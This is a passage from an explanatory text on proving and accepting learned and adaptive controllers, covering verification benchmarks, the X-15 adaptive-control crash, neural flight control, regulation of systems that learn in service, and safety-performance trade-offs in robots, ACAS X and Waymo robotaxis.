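The spacecraft docking benchmark remains unsolved. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft has to obey the same distance-dependent speed limit as in the monitor experiments. Simulations looked safe, but the computed set of possible states grew too large for a proof. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved shape of the speed limit. The narrow margin probably adds to the difficulty, because the fastest permitted start is at 0.396 metres per second and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403. A tool called JuliaReach found a proof for an easier version, in which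 its developers had halved the range of starting speeds.

### Training the policy and the proof together

Engineers can make proofs easier by planning for them during training. One benchmark has two controllers for a robot that must drive around an obstacle to a goal. The first learned through standard reinforcement learning. The second learned from sets of possible states instead of single states, which discourages it from reacting very differently to similar states. A tool called CORA verified the first controller in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, took 135 and 22 seconds, and a third, JuliaReach, could verify only the second controller.

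A more ambitious approach is to train a second network as a certificate. This network computes a number h for every state, much like the control barrier functions that engineers write by hand for monitors. The verifier has to prove two things:

1. In every unsafe state, h is negative.
2. If h is zero or more, it will still be zero or more after the policy's next action.

A system that starts with h at or above zero then stays safe for any number of steps, so the verifier never has to follow a long trajectory. For the car that halves its error e at each step, suppose that any error above 1 metre is unsafe. A suitable certificate is

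h = 1 − ReLU(e) − ReLU(−e)

which is 1 minus the size of the error. If the error is at most 1 metre now, it will be at most half a metre after the next step. This single check proves that the car is safe after ten steps or ten million.

Designers can train the policy and certificate on sampled states, then use a verifier to search for a state that breaks either condition. They add any state it finds to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier proves that no such state exists. The process may never reach a proof, but if it does, the proof is valid regardless of how the certificate was produced.

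The 2026 competition included two tests of learned certificates. Cersyve, a benchmark from a project that includes verification-guided training, had 12 networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. Some of the certificates had only initial training, and others had been tuned further. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The second benchmark used a Lyapunov function, a stricter kind of certificate that also shows that the system settles at its target. Two tools solved all 80 of its problems, 68 of them with proofs, while no other tool proved any. The network in the second benchmark had only 275 weights, so these results don't show that the tools could verify a network that drives a car by camera.

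### What the proof takes for granted

A verifier needs the requirement as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. That is simple for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But nobody can write a formula for which combinations of pixels in a camera image show a pedestrian, so nobody can express "brakes for every pedestrian" in terms of those pixels.

Researchers can partly get round this by using another network to generate the images. In one competition benchmark, an image generator produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the verifier checks the generator together with the network that assesses its pictures. The verifier can then check a range of distances and surroundings instead of a range of pixel values. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, but only eight of the results were proofs. Such a proof covers only pictures that the generator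 can produce, so it doesn't cover a vehicle lying on its side if the generator never learned to draw one.

The model of the world can also be wrong, which was the other half of the York objection. In a benchmark from Sasaki and colleagues, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes at 2 m/s². All four tools proved that the gap stays safe for five seconds, and the slowest took about three seconds to do so. But cars can brake several times harder, and the proofs don't cover that.

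Whether a controller can be proved to meet a requirement can depend on how often it is assumed to update its command. Three tools proved that a controller updating every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the required position in time. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the same controller as reacting continuously and found that the pendulum arrived too late from one starting point. Both results can be correct, but each applies only to machines with the timing that was modelled.

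A proof applies only to the weights that the verifier checked. When engineers retrain an ACAS Xu network to remove one violation, they have to prove all its other properties again, because retraining may have broken them. For networks of that size, this now usually takes seconds per property. Some tools, such as NNV, can also produce proofs that still hold after small changes to the weights.

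## What happens when the rules keep changing after deployment?

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke apart over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. It was the only one of NASA's three X-15s whose controller, the MH-96, adjusted itself in flight. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace accident has killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The MH-96, which contained no neural network, adjusted one number for each axis of rotation, so engineers could work out in detail what went wrong.

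### A gain at the edge of instability

The X-15 flew in both dense air and near-vacuum, so a tail movement that turned it sharply at low altitude did almost nothing at 350,000 feet. The MH-96 controller compared the rotation rate the pilot had asked for with the actual rate, then multiplied the difference by a number called the gain to set the tail movement. With a gain of 0.5, a difference of 4 degrees per second produces 2 degrees of tail movement.

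In a simplified version, each correction turns an error e into

(1 − Kb) × e

where K is the gain and b is the effect of the tail in the surrounding air. If K is 0.5 and b is 1, the error halves each time. If the aircraft descends and b rises to 5, the factor is −1.5, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4. The aircraft swings further each time. The critical gain is the one at which Kb equals 2, and designers of conventional controllers usually stay below about half of it.

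The MH-96 deliberately worked close to the critical gain. It measured the rapid wobble in its own commands and calculated

y = size of the wobble − permitted size

It lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. This made the aircraft respond in nearly the same way at any speed and height, without measurements of the air outside.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes benefits over 65 flights. The controller damped the aircraft's swings early in re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. It also coped when a coating made one half of the tail an inch thicker than the other. But a controller that compensates for faults can also hide them. Pilots noticed only one of the ten electronic failures that occurred during the programme.

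### Why the gain stayed high

The gain could fall only if the wobble showed up in the measurement, but the electronics could carry signals only up to a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 units, and a large, slow command with a wobble on top varies between 12 and 16. The circuit cuts the signal to a constant 10, so the measurement shows no wobble. The calculated y is then negative, and the gain rises when it should fall.

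NASA found that large signals had masked the wobble in this way on two flights, during which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch commands drove them at full speed, they could not also control roll. Looseness in the mechanical controls also delayed the drop in gain during re-entry.

Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, sparking in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. Adams came out of it after three turns, in a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up.

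Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined how the aircraft and its controller might together have caused the crash, and designed a modern replacement for the MH-96. In a conference paper on the same work, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much as the real one had. Oscillations in its control signals kept the gain changer from setting the gain correctly.

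Their replacement controller recovered from the same failure. Before it adapts, it subtracts the part of the error caused by the tail's limited range. If the error is 8 units and 5 of them occur because the tail is already at its stop, the controller adapts only to the other 3. Otherwise it would keep changing its parameters to correct an error that no parameter change can remove.

Dydek went too far in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007) in concluding that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, whereas the real one did. Barshi and colleagues also blame equipment that nobody had tested for flight, a ground crew that did not abort, and a display that Adams seems to have misread. They believe he forgot to switch the MH-96 off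 when he took manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. In his slides, Rushby attributes the crash simply to adaptive control, which leaves out most of these factors.

Even so, the MH-96 shows a weakness of fixed limits. Its designers set a minimum and a maximum gain. The maximum suited near-vacuum but was far above the critical value in denser air, so a gain within the permitted range could still make the aircraft unstable.

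### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA later tried using neural networks to adapt the controls of a modified F-15. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe software that stored measurements of how the aircraft responded and used them to change the control gains. In 2006 the network learned during flight while engineers simulated failures.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) describe two tests of a flight-control network in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. In one, they made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wings) moved, and the network improved its stability. In the other, they froze one half of the tailplane. The pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion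 and make it worse.

Rushby warns that a controller and its adaptation mechanism work on the same task and can interfere with each other. A pilot also adjusts to the aircraft's behaviour, so a mixed result isn't surprising. NASA redesigned the controller to reduce oscillations and reported significantly better performance.

The network on the F-15 already had simple limits. Bosworth's slides show a cap on each weight and a dead zone, meaning errors below a certain size did not change the weights. A dead zone keeps sensor noise from slowly altering the controller. But a cap on a weight is hard to relate to a hazard, because a single weight usually has no meaning of its own.

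### Limits that an engineer can interpret

Kurd and Kelly at the University of York designed a network in which the limits do have a meaning. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, call it a Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network. Its development goes through these steps:

1. Experts write down the rules they know, even if the list is incomplete or partly wrong.
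2. Engineers examine the rules for hazards and add or change rules to prevent them.
3. An algorithm converts the rules into a network, in which each rule keeps its own place.
4. The network trains on data. Training may change the rules and add new ones.
5. Between rounds of training, engineers extract the rules and examine them again. They correct dangerous rules by hand or choose extra training data.
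6. Engineers work out how each rule could become dangerous if its values changed, and set limits to prevent this.
7. In service, the network may change values within those limits, but it may not add rules or change its structure.

Engineers can extract the rules again at any time to find out what has changed.

The rules are fuzzy, which means that a condition can be partly true. Take an invented fuel controller for a jet engine with two rules:

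A: if the turbine is cool, set the fuel flow to 10

B: if the turbine is hot, set the fuel flow to 4

At 600 °C the turbine counts as fully cool and at 900 °C as fully hot. At 700 °C it is two thirds cool and one third hot, so the fuel flow is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 4 = 8.

If the hazard analysis allows the value in rule A to vary between 9 and 11, and the value in rule B between 3 and 5, the fuel flow at 700 °C must lie between 7 and 9, whatever the controller learns. The flow also can't jump suddenly, because the largest permitted difference between the rules is 8 units, spread over 300 degrees. Engineers can't know in advance which values the controller will settle on, but they can check the whole permitted range before delivery. Alexander and colleagues find the method attractive because it assures the limits rather than the exact behaviour.

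As an engine wears, it needs more fuel for the same thrust. The controller might raise the value in rule A from 10 to 10.6 to compensate. If the engine needed 11.5, the value would stop at its limit of 11 and the engine would deliver too little thrust. The maintenance crew could also treat a value that reaches its limit as a sign that the engine needs attention.

Kurd and Kelly applied the method to this problem in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005). They report that their controller could adapt to engine degradation and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. They tested it on a computer model of an engine, so the results show that the method is workable but not how it would perform on a real engine over years of wear.

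The method scales poorly. If each input has five descriptions, such as "very cool" to "very hot", a complete set of rules has 25 entries for two inputs and 15,625 for six. A set of rules for the pixels of a camera image is not feasible.

It also depends on engineers foreseeing the hazards. Suppose the temperature sensor starts to read 100 degrees too low. At a true 900 °C, the controller above would set the fuel flow to 6 instead of 4, although both rules are within their limits. Permitted values can also combine badly, as with the MH-96. If fuel flow changes steeply with temperature, an engine that responds slowly might surge back and forth, so engineers have to test the steepest combination the limits allow.

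Tighter limits make the analysis easier but leave less room to adapt. Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* acknowledges this and mentions the extreme case of allowing learning during development but not in service.

### Adapting only the last layer

Neural-Fly, a controller for drones in strong wind, uses a larger network but lets only a small part of it change. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) published it in 2022. It predicts the force of the wind on the drone as

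a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature that a neural network computes from the drone's motion. The researchers trained this network beforehand on 12 minutes of flight data and then froze it. During flight, only the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on change. They form the last layer of the network.

For example, if φ₁ is 2 and φ₂ is 1, coefficients of 1 and 0.5 predict a force of 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 newtons. If the drone's motion implies a force of 3.5 newtons, the controller raises the coefficients. Because the prediction is a weighted sum of the coefficients, the researchers could use established control theory to prove that the drone's distance from its intended path shrinks quickly until it is within a certain bound.

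In a wind tunnel, the drone flew in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, about twice the highest speed in its training data. According to Caltech, its tracking error was 2.5 to 4 times smaller than that of comparable adaptive controllers without a neural network.

The proof's bound on how far the drone strays from its path grows if the wind changes faster or if the frozen features describe the wind's effect poorly. Nobody can know beforehand how well the features will describe conditions that the training data did not include. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the path itself is safe, so the drone still needs a planner or an external monitor to keep it from following a path into a wall.

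Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to ground vehicles in *MAGIC-VFM*. Their network also takes in camera images of the terrain, and again only its last layer changes while the vehicle drives. He, Choudhary and Shi (2024) extended the adaptation to every layer while keeping a stability guarantee. The features themselves can then change, but no part of the network stays as engineers tested it.

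### Forgetting

When a network learns something new, it can lose behaviour it already had. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting if the loss is severe. It happens because the network uses the same weights for different situations, as the invented driving network did for buses and cones.

The warehouse robot from the discussion of monitors needs 4 metres to brake on a dry floor and 8 on a wet one. Suppose it predicts its braking distance as

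w₁ + w₂ × wet

where "wet" is 1 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. Both weights are 4, so both predictions are right. The warehouse then puts a non-slip coating on the areas that are often wet, and the robot now needs only 6 metres there. After many stops in those areas, the learning algorithm has lowered both weights to 3, because both contributed equally to the error.

The prediction for wet floors is now right, but the prediction for dry floors has fallen to 3 metres. The robot passed its dry-floor tests before delivery and hasn't been on a dry floor since. The next time it brakes on one, it starts a metre too late and hits the boxes at 2 metres per second.

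Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria require that learning must not make a previously valid output faulty. Their network makes such forgetting less likely, because each update changes only the rules that apply at that moment, but it doesn't prevent it completely. For example, learning at 700 °C also changes the rule for a hot turbine, which affects the fuel flow at 900 °C, though the limits cap the damage.

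Neural-Fly can't lose its features because they are frozen. Its coefficients change constantly, but the drone doesn't need to store the values that suited earlier wind conditions because it can quickly estimate new ones.

For networks without such a structure, engineers usually mix old examples into the new training data. If the robot had kept retraining on some of its old dry-floor stops, the algorithm would have lowered w₂ to 2 and left w₁ at 4. This works only for situations that someone kept examples of. Engineers can also keep a fixed set of tests and run them on each updated network before it takes control.

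### Learning in releases

Most deployed systems, including robotaxis, adapt only offline. The company collects data from its machines, trains a new version, tests it and sends it out as an update. Every machine runs the same version, so engineers can reproduce a fault and return to the previous version. If each car learned on its own, the company would soon have a different policy to test for every car.

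Releases still carry the risks of change. Retraining can cause forgetting too, and Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault even though no car was learning on the road. But releases give engineers a chance to find such faults before the public encounters them.

Frequent releases also weaken the statistical evidence from earlier driving. Suppose a company's cars drive two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in the autumn of 2025, and it releases a new version every six weeks. Each version then drives 12 million miles. If a version has no fatal crashes, the usual statistical rule shows only that its fatal crash rate is probably below one per 4 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one death per 80 million miles.

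The company therefore has to count miles driven by earlier versions, which is reasonable only if the new version is no worse. Tests can support that assumption for common situations, but there is little evidence for rare ones. There would be even less evidence for the current version of a system that learned continuously.

### How approval bodies treat change

Safety approval traditionally applies to a fixed design. A manufacturer shows that the design meets the requirements and asks for approval again if it makes a significant change. A frozen network fits this process because each release is a new design, but a system that learns in service changes its design without anyone applying for new approval.

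The FAA's roadmap likewise distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in operation, and treats them as needing different kinds of assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more restrictive. Its March 2024 guidance covers only machine learning whose training ends before operation. EASA's first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, builds on that guidance.

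One reason for the caution is technical. Engineers normally show that a flight controller has a margin, for example that its gain could double before the aircraft became unstable. Dydek points out that the standard methods for calculating margins apply to linear controllers with fixed parameters. They work once an adaptive controller has settled, but not while it is adapting, which is when the aircraft is most likely to be in trouble.

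The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows more change in medical devices. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices with AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one device to another.

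A plan of this kind for an insulin pump might allow the manufacturer to retrain the pump's glucose predictions on new data from the same type of sensor, provided the new version misses no more than 2 per cent of dangerous lows on a fixed set of tests. Extending the pump's use to young children would be outside the plan and need a new application.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar rule. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European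 Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Both approaches resemble Kurd and Kelly's limits, because the authority approves a range of changes instead of one fixed design. They also share their main weakness, since the manufacturer has to foresee which changes will be needed and which will be dangerous. A pass mark on a fixed test set may also fail to reveal forgetting in situations the tests don't cover.

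The AI Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own legislation. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to robots and other machines from 20 January 2027. It requires that a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" not take it beyond its defined task and movement space. It also requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning to produce such behaviour.

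Rules on software updates for cars differ between countries. Where UN Regulation 156 applies, a manufacturer must assess before each update whether it affects the vehicle's approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo needed no federal approval for its August 2025 release.

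## How much performance does safety cost, and who decides?

Whoever approves a range of permitted changes, or sets a limit on risk, has to decide how strict to be. A stricter limit often makes the machine slower or less useful. The trade-off is easy to calculate for the delivery robot at the blind corner, which can cross in 6 seconds with a 2 per cent risk of a near-collision, or in 10 seconds with a 0.2 per cent risk.

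### The price of a limit

If the robot mixes fast and slow crossings, its average time and risk lie on a straight line between those two points. This line is the robot's safety-performance frontier, the set of policies that can't perform better without adding risk. A policy of pausing needlessly for 2 seconds and then crossing fast is not on the frontier. It takes 8 seconds at a risk of 2 per cent, whereas crossing fast half the time and slowly the other half also averages 8 seconds but at a risk of only 1.1 per cent.

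Going from slow to fast saves 4 seconds and adds 1.8 percentage points of risk, or about 2.2 seconds per point. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent therefore adds 0.22 seconds to the average crossing. Over many crossings, the robot takes 222 extra seconds for each near-collision it prevents. The Lagrange multiplier λ measures the same trade-off, in seconds per near-collision, which is why the robot changed speed during training whenever λ passed 222.

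An owner who sets the limit at 0.5 per cent in effect values a near-collision at 222 seconds of robot time, and can check the limit by asking whether that value is right. If the owner would give up ten minutes to prevent one, the limit is too loose and the robot should always go slowly.

### A detector moves the frontier

So far the robot has had no information about what is behind the corner. Suppose someone is there 10 per cent of the time. When someone is there, the chance of a near-collision is 20 per cent for a fast crossing and 2 per cent for a slow one. There is no risk when the corner is empty, so the averages are still 2 per cent for fast crossings and 0.2 per cent for slow ones.

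The owner now installs a detector that catches 90 per cent of occupied corners and gives a false alarm at 10 per cent of empty ones. The robot slows down only after an alarm. In 1,000 crossings, 100 corners are occupied. The detector catches 90 of them, and the slow crossings at those corners produce 1.8 near-collisions on average. It misses the other 10, where the fast crossings produce 2 on average. The risk is 3.8 near-collisions in 1,000 crossings. The detector also gives 90 false alarms, so the robot crosses slowly 180 times and fast 820 times.

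| Policy | Risk of a near-collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.2% | 10 seconds |
| No detector, fast one time in six | 0.5% | 9.33 seconds |
| Detector, slow only after an alarm | 0.38% | 6.72 seconds |
| Always fast | 2% | 6 seconds |

With the detector, the robot is both safer and faster than under the best policy that meets the 0.5 per cent limit without it. The detector also changes how much time further safety takes. Switching from "always fast" to the detector policy adds only 44 seconds per near-collision prevented. Switching from the detector policy to "always slow" adds about 1,800 seconds for each further one prevented, because most of the extra slow crossings are at empty corners.

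The gain lasts only as long as the detector works well. If dust or poor light reduces its catch rate to 50 per cent, the risk rises to 1.1 per cent, more than twice the limit. The robot also gets slightly faster.

Better information can also reveal a problem hidden by averages. After an alarm, the corner is occupied half the time, so even a slow crossing carries a 1 per cent risk, which breaks a limit of 0.5 per cent for each crossing. Those crossings were just as dangerous before, but nobody could tell them apart from the rest. The robot can now wait until the alarm clears.

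When a designer reports that making a robot safer slows it down, the trade-off may be real, or the robot may lack a detector. The designer can check by looking for a design that is both safer and faster. Finding one proves that the old design was poor, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Near-collisions against needless alerts

Aviation engineers have quantified a similar trade-off. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on large airliners worldwide, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over several decades. Its successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft. A computer generates the ACAS X rules by searching for those with the lowest expected cost.

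Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, defined the cost of an encounter between two aircraft as

cost = C + λA

where C is 1 if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the system tells the pilot to manoeuvre, and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.1, ten alerts count as much as one near-collision, so an alert is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than about 10 percentage points.

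Designers need to penalize alerts because pilots stop relying on a system that warns them too often. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, reports that TCAS alerts so frequently near some parallel runways that pilots often switch off its advisories on approach. They then get no advisories if another aircraft does stray into their path.

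Varying λ produces different policies. Kochenderfer and his co-workers proved that each lies on the frontier, so no other policy has the same alert rate and fewer near-collisions. The proof applies to the computer model of aircraft motion, and only if the computer divides the possible situations finely enough. In one simple simulation, the optimised policies never got the conflict rate below 0.6 per cent, while cruder rules reached zero by alerting often.

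The team then ran 500,000 more realistic encounters with TCAS and with an early version of the new logic, for which λ was 0.1.

| | No system | TCAS | New logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with an alert | none | 51.1% | 13.1% |
| Near-collisions per million encounters | 3,110 | 172 | 424 |

About one TCAS alert in 174 prevented a near-collision, compared with one in 45 for the new logic. But the new logic allowed more than twice as many near-collisions. Which system is better depends on λ. Per million encounters, the new logic had 252 more near-collisions and 380,000 fewer alerts, so anyone willing to accept more than about 1,500 extra alerts to prevent one near-collision should have preferred TCAS.

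In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than one near-collision in ten is an actual collision. On that estimate, the break-even point is at least 15,000 alerts per collision. That many alerts may be justified, because a collision between two airliners can kill hundreds of people.

Later versions reduced both collision risk and alerts, so designers did not have to choose between them. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reported 47 per cent less collision risk than TCAS and 40 per cent fewer alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reported 59 per cent less risk and 59 per cent fewer alerts. These figures come from simulations, partly of real encounters. They show that TCAS was far from the best achievable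 trade-off between safety and alerts, and that it could have avoided most of its needless alerts without becoming less safe.

Part of the improvement came from delaying some alerts. If another aircraft is approaching at nearly the same height, ACAS X may wait until it is clearer which of the two will end up higher, because an earlier alert might send the pilot the wrong way and the system would then have to reverse it. People who had worked on TCAS for years found this surprising.

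### Tuning by committee and by hand

The weights in ACAS X took nine rounds of tuning. In the first round, the system reversed its own advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds, and the aircraft still came too close. Holland and her co-authors raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The second change turned a weight into an absolute rule, because no reduction in other penalties can outweigh an infinite one.

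A lower total can also hide a worse result in one kind of situation. The 2012 version issued 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways. Its designers had left those approaches out of the model, and later gave them a separate set of rules.

ACAS X was meant to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. By 2013 it did so on all but one of many measures. The exception was that it strengthened issued alerts 6 per cent more often than TCAS did. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest advice likely to be safe and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a disruptive manoeuvre and then weakens it. That is a good reason to accept the exception. Applying the target literally would have meant rejecting a system with less than half the collision risk of TCAS.

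### What safety costs in benchmarks

Tests on simulated robots show both real trade-offs and poor designs. Wagner and colleagues tested 11 training methods on Point Goal with a limit of zero violations. Six of the results follow.

| Method | Episodes without violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 |
| P3O | 64% | 0.05 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
| RCPO | 85% | 0.0 |
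| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 |

Apart from P3O, the safer methods get less reward, and the loss for each gain in safety grows as the methods get safer. For each additional percentage point of safe episodes, reward falls by about 0.04 units between CUP and FOCOPS, 0.12 between FOCOPS and SB-TRPO, and 0.14 between SB-TRPO and RCPO. It falls by 0.8 between RCPO and C-TRPO, although the difference in safety between those two is smaller than the variation between training runs.

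P3O is less safe than SB-TRPO and worse at the task, so safety can't be the reason for its low reward. In a clearer example, a hopping robot had to obey a speed limit. FOCOPS and C-TRPO both kept to the limit in practically every episode, but FOCOPS earned a reward of 970 and C-TRPO earned 4. An engineer who had tried only C-TRPO might have concluded that the robot can't hop properly while obeying the limit.

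Within a single method, the trade-off can be quite regular. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a set share of the possible reduction in cost, which measures unsafe behaviour. When Wagner and colleagues varied that share between 60 and 90 per cent, reward and safety traded off along a nearly straight line. The line describes only SB-TRPO, and a better method might achieve more reward at every level of safety.

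### When a monitor costs nothing

Many researchers assume that a safety monitor must make a learned policy worse at its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that this need not be so in the long run. Their proof concerns a perfect monitor, which meets two conditions in every state from which the system can still stay safe forever:

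1. Whatever the policy proposes, the monitor lets through only an action that keeps the system in the safe set.
2. If the proposed action already does so, the monitor doesn't change it.

A monitored policy can carry out only safe actions, so it can't perform better than the best safe policy. The best safe policy never triggers the monitor, so it runs exactly as it would without one. A learning algorithm that finds the best monitored policy therefore matches the performance of the best safe policy, and it needs no information about the monitor to do so.

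However, the comparison is with the best policy that never fails, not the fastest policy overall. The warehouse robot still has to slow down near a shelf if it must never hit a person who steps out from behind it. The theorem guarantees only that the monitor adds no further loss. It also doesn't apply to the delivery robot if a near-collision counts as a failure, because a robot that has to cross that corner has no safe set.

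The other assumptions are also demanding. The system has to start in the safe set, its surroundings must not change their behaviour over time, and the rewards must stay within fixed bounds. The learning algorithm has to converge on the best policy, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. The same monitor must be present in training and in use, so the theorem doesn't cover a policy that comes to depend on the monitor if the monitor later breaks down.

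Real monitors are rarely perfect. One that is always set for a wet floor slows the warehouse robot too early on a dry one, and training cannot recover the lost time. Exact methods for computing the largest safe set work only for systems with up to about six continuous variables. The benchmark that Oh and colleagues used has more than 40, so they trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and to act as the backup controller.

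Two monitors ran on a simulated car in two tasks. One task had a goal and pillars, and in the other the car had to circle quickly inside a wall. The first monitor relied on the network's estimate of whether the car was still safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a monitor. The second simulated the backup controller's path, like the pendulum monitor, and checked that the path ended in a state known to be safe. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task.

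Neither monitor lowered the final reward. On the circling task, the second monitor raised it substantially, probably because the car wasted less of its training on crashes. The pillars and walls never moved, so the tasks were easier in that respect than benchmarks that change the layout every episode.

The second monitor could be so reliable because the simulated car is always safe once it has stopped.

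### When stopping causes the problem

A stationary car isn't always safe in a city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. CBS News lists the episode among the software's problems in the city, along with traffic disruption during the Fourth of July fireworks.

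Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was much smaller, and that it would now adapt them.

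A precaution that causes little delay on an ordinary day can cause long delays in a blackout. In an invented example, each car asks remote staff for confirmation at one in 20 dark traffic signals, and the staff can answer 240 requests an hour. On an ordinary day the fleet meets 100 dark signals an hour and makes 5 requests, so each car waits for seconds. In a blackout it meets 6,000 an hour and makes 300 requests, so the queue grows by 60 cars an hour. After three hours, 180 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will block its lane for 45 minutes.

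Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem, because it appears only when many cars are cautious at the same time. Engineers would also miss it if they counted only collisions involving their own cars, since a car stopped in a junction would appear almost risk-free even with an ambulance stuck behind it.

Removing the confirmations would bring back whatever risk they were meant to prevent. But the confirmations can also be wrong. Three weeks later, a remote Waymo agent in Austin wrongly told a car that there was no active school bus ahead.

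### Two standards for acceptance

Even when the frontier between safety and performance is known, someone still has to choose a point on it. Alexander and colleagues set out two standards that an authority could use to accept an adaptive flight controller.

The first requirement is that the aircraft be at least as safe as one with a conventional controller. Its maker would have to show that the two aircraft behave practically the same in normal flight and in abnormal flight that the conventional controller can handle. The adaptive controller must also keep the aircraft safe in some situations where the conventional one would lose the aircraft, without adding risk elsewhere.

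The second standard is that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable, which British safety engineers abbreviate to ALARP. Here the maker argues four points:

1. Adaptation keeps the aircraft safe in situations where a conventional controller would not.
2. No other technique could provide this benefit.
3. Reducing the remaining risk further would cost more than it is worth.
4. The remaining risk is tolerable.

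The third test is stricter in its usual British form, which allows a company to refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The two standards can lead to different decisions about the same machine. Suppose a hospital replaces the delivery robot that had no detector (0.5 per cent risk) with the one that has a detector (0.38 per cent). The new robot is safer, so it meets the first standard. Under ALARP, the hospital must also ask whether the robot could go slowly all the time, which would add half an hour of robot time for each near-collision prevented. If patients on crutches use the corridor, half an hour hardly seems disproportionate, and the hospital would have to slow the robot down or find a better detector.

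The first standard requires a baseline, and robotaxis have no conventional counterpart. They can be compared with human drivers, but the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo chose an attentive driver for its comparison after the collision in Santa Monica. A low baseline also makes the standard too easy to meet. A system only slightly better than TCAS would have passed, even though a far better one was possible.

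A system can reduce total harm while causing some new harm. In simulations by Holland and colleagues, for every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without a system, 36 happened with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. But the system's own advice caused about 16 of the 36 and 8 of the 15. Safety analysts usually pay more attention to near-collisions a system causes than to those it fails to prevent. Victims' families would probably do the same, although deaths of both kinds count equally in a total.

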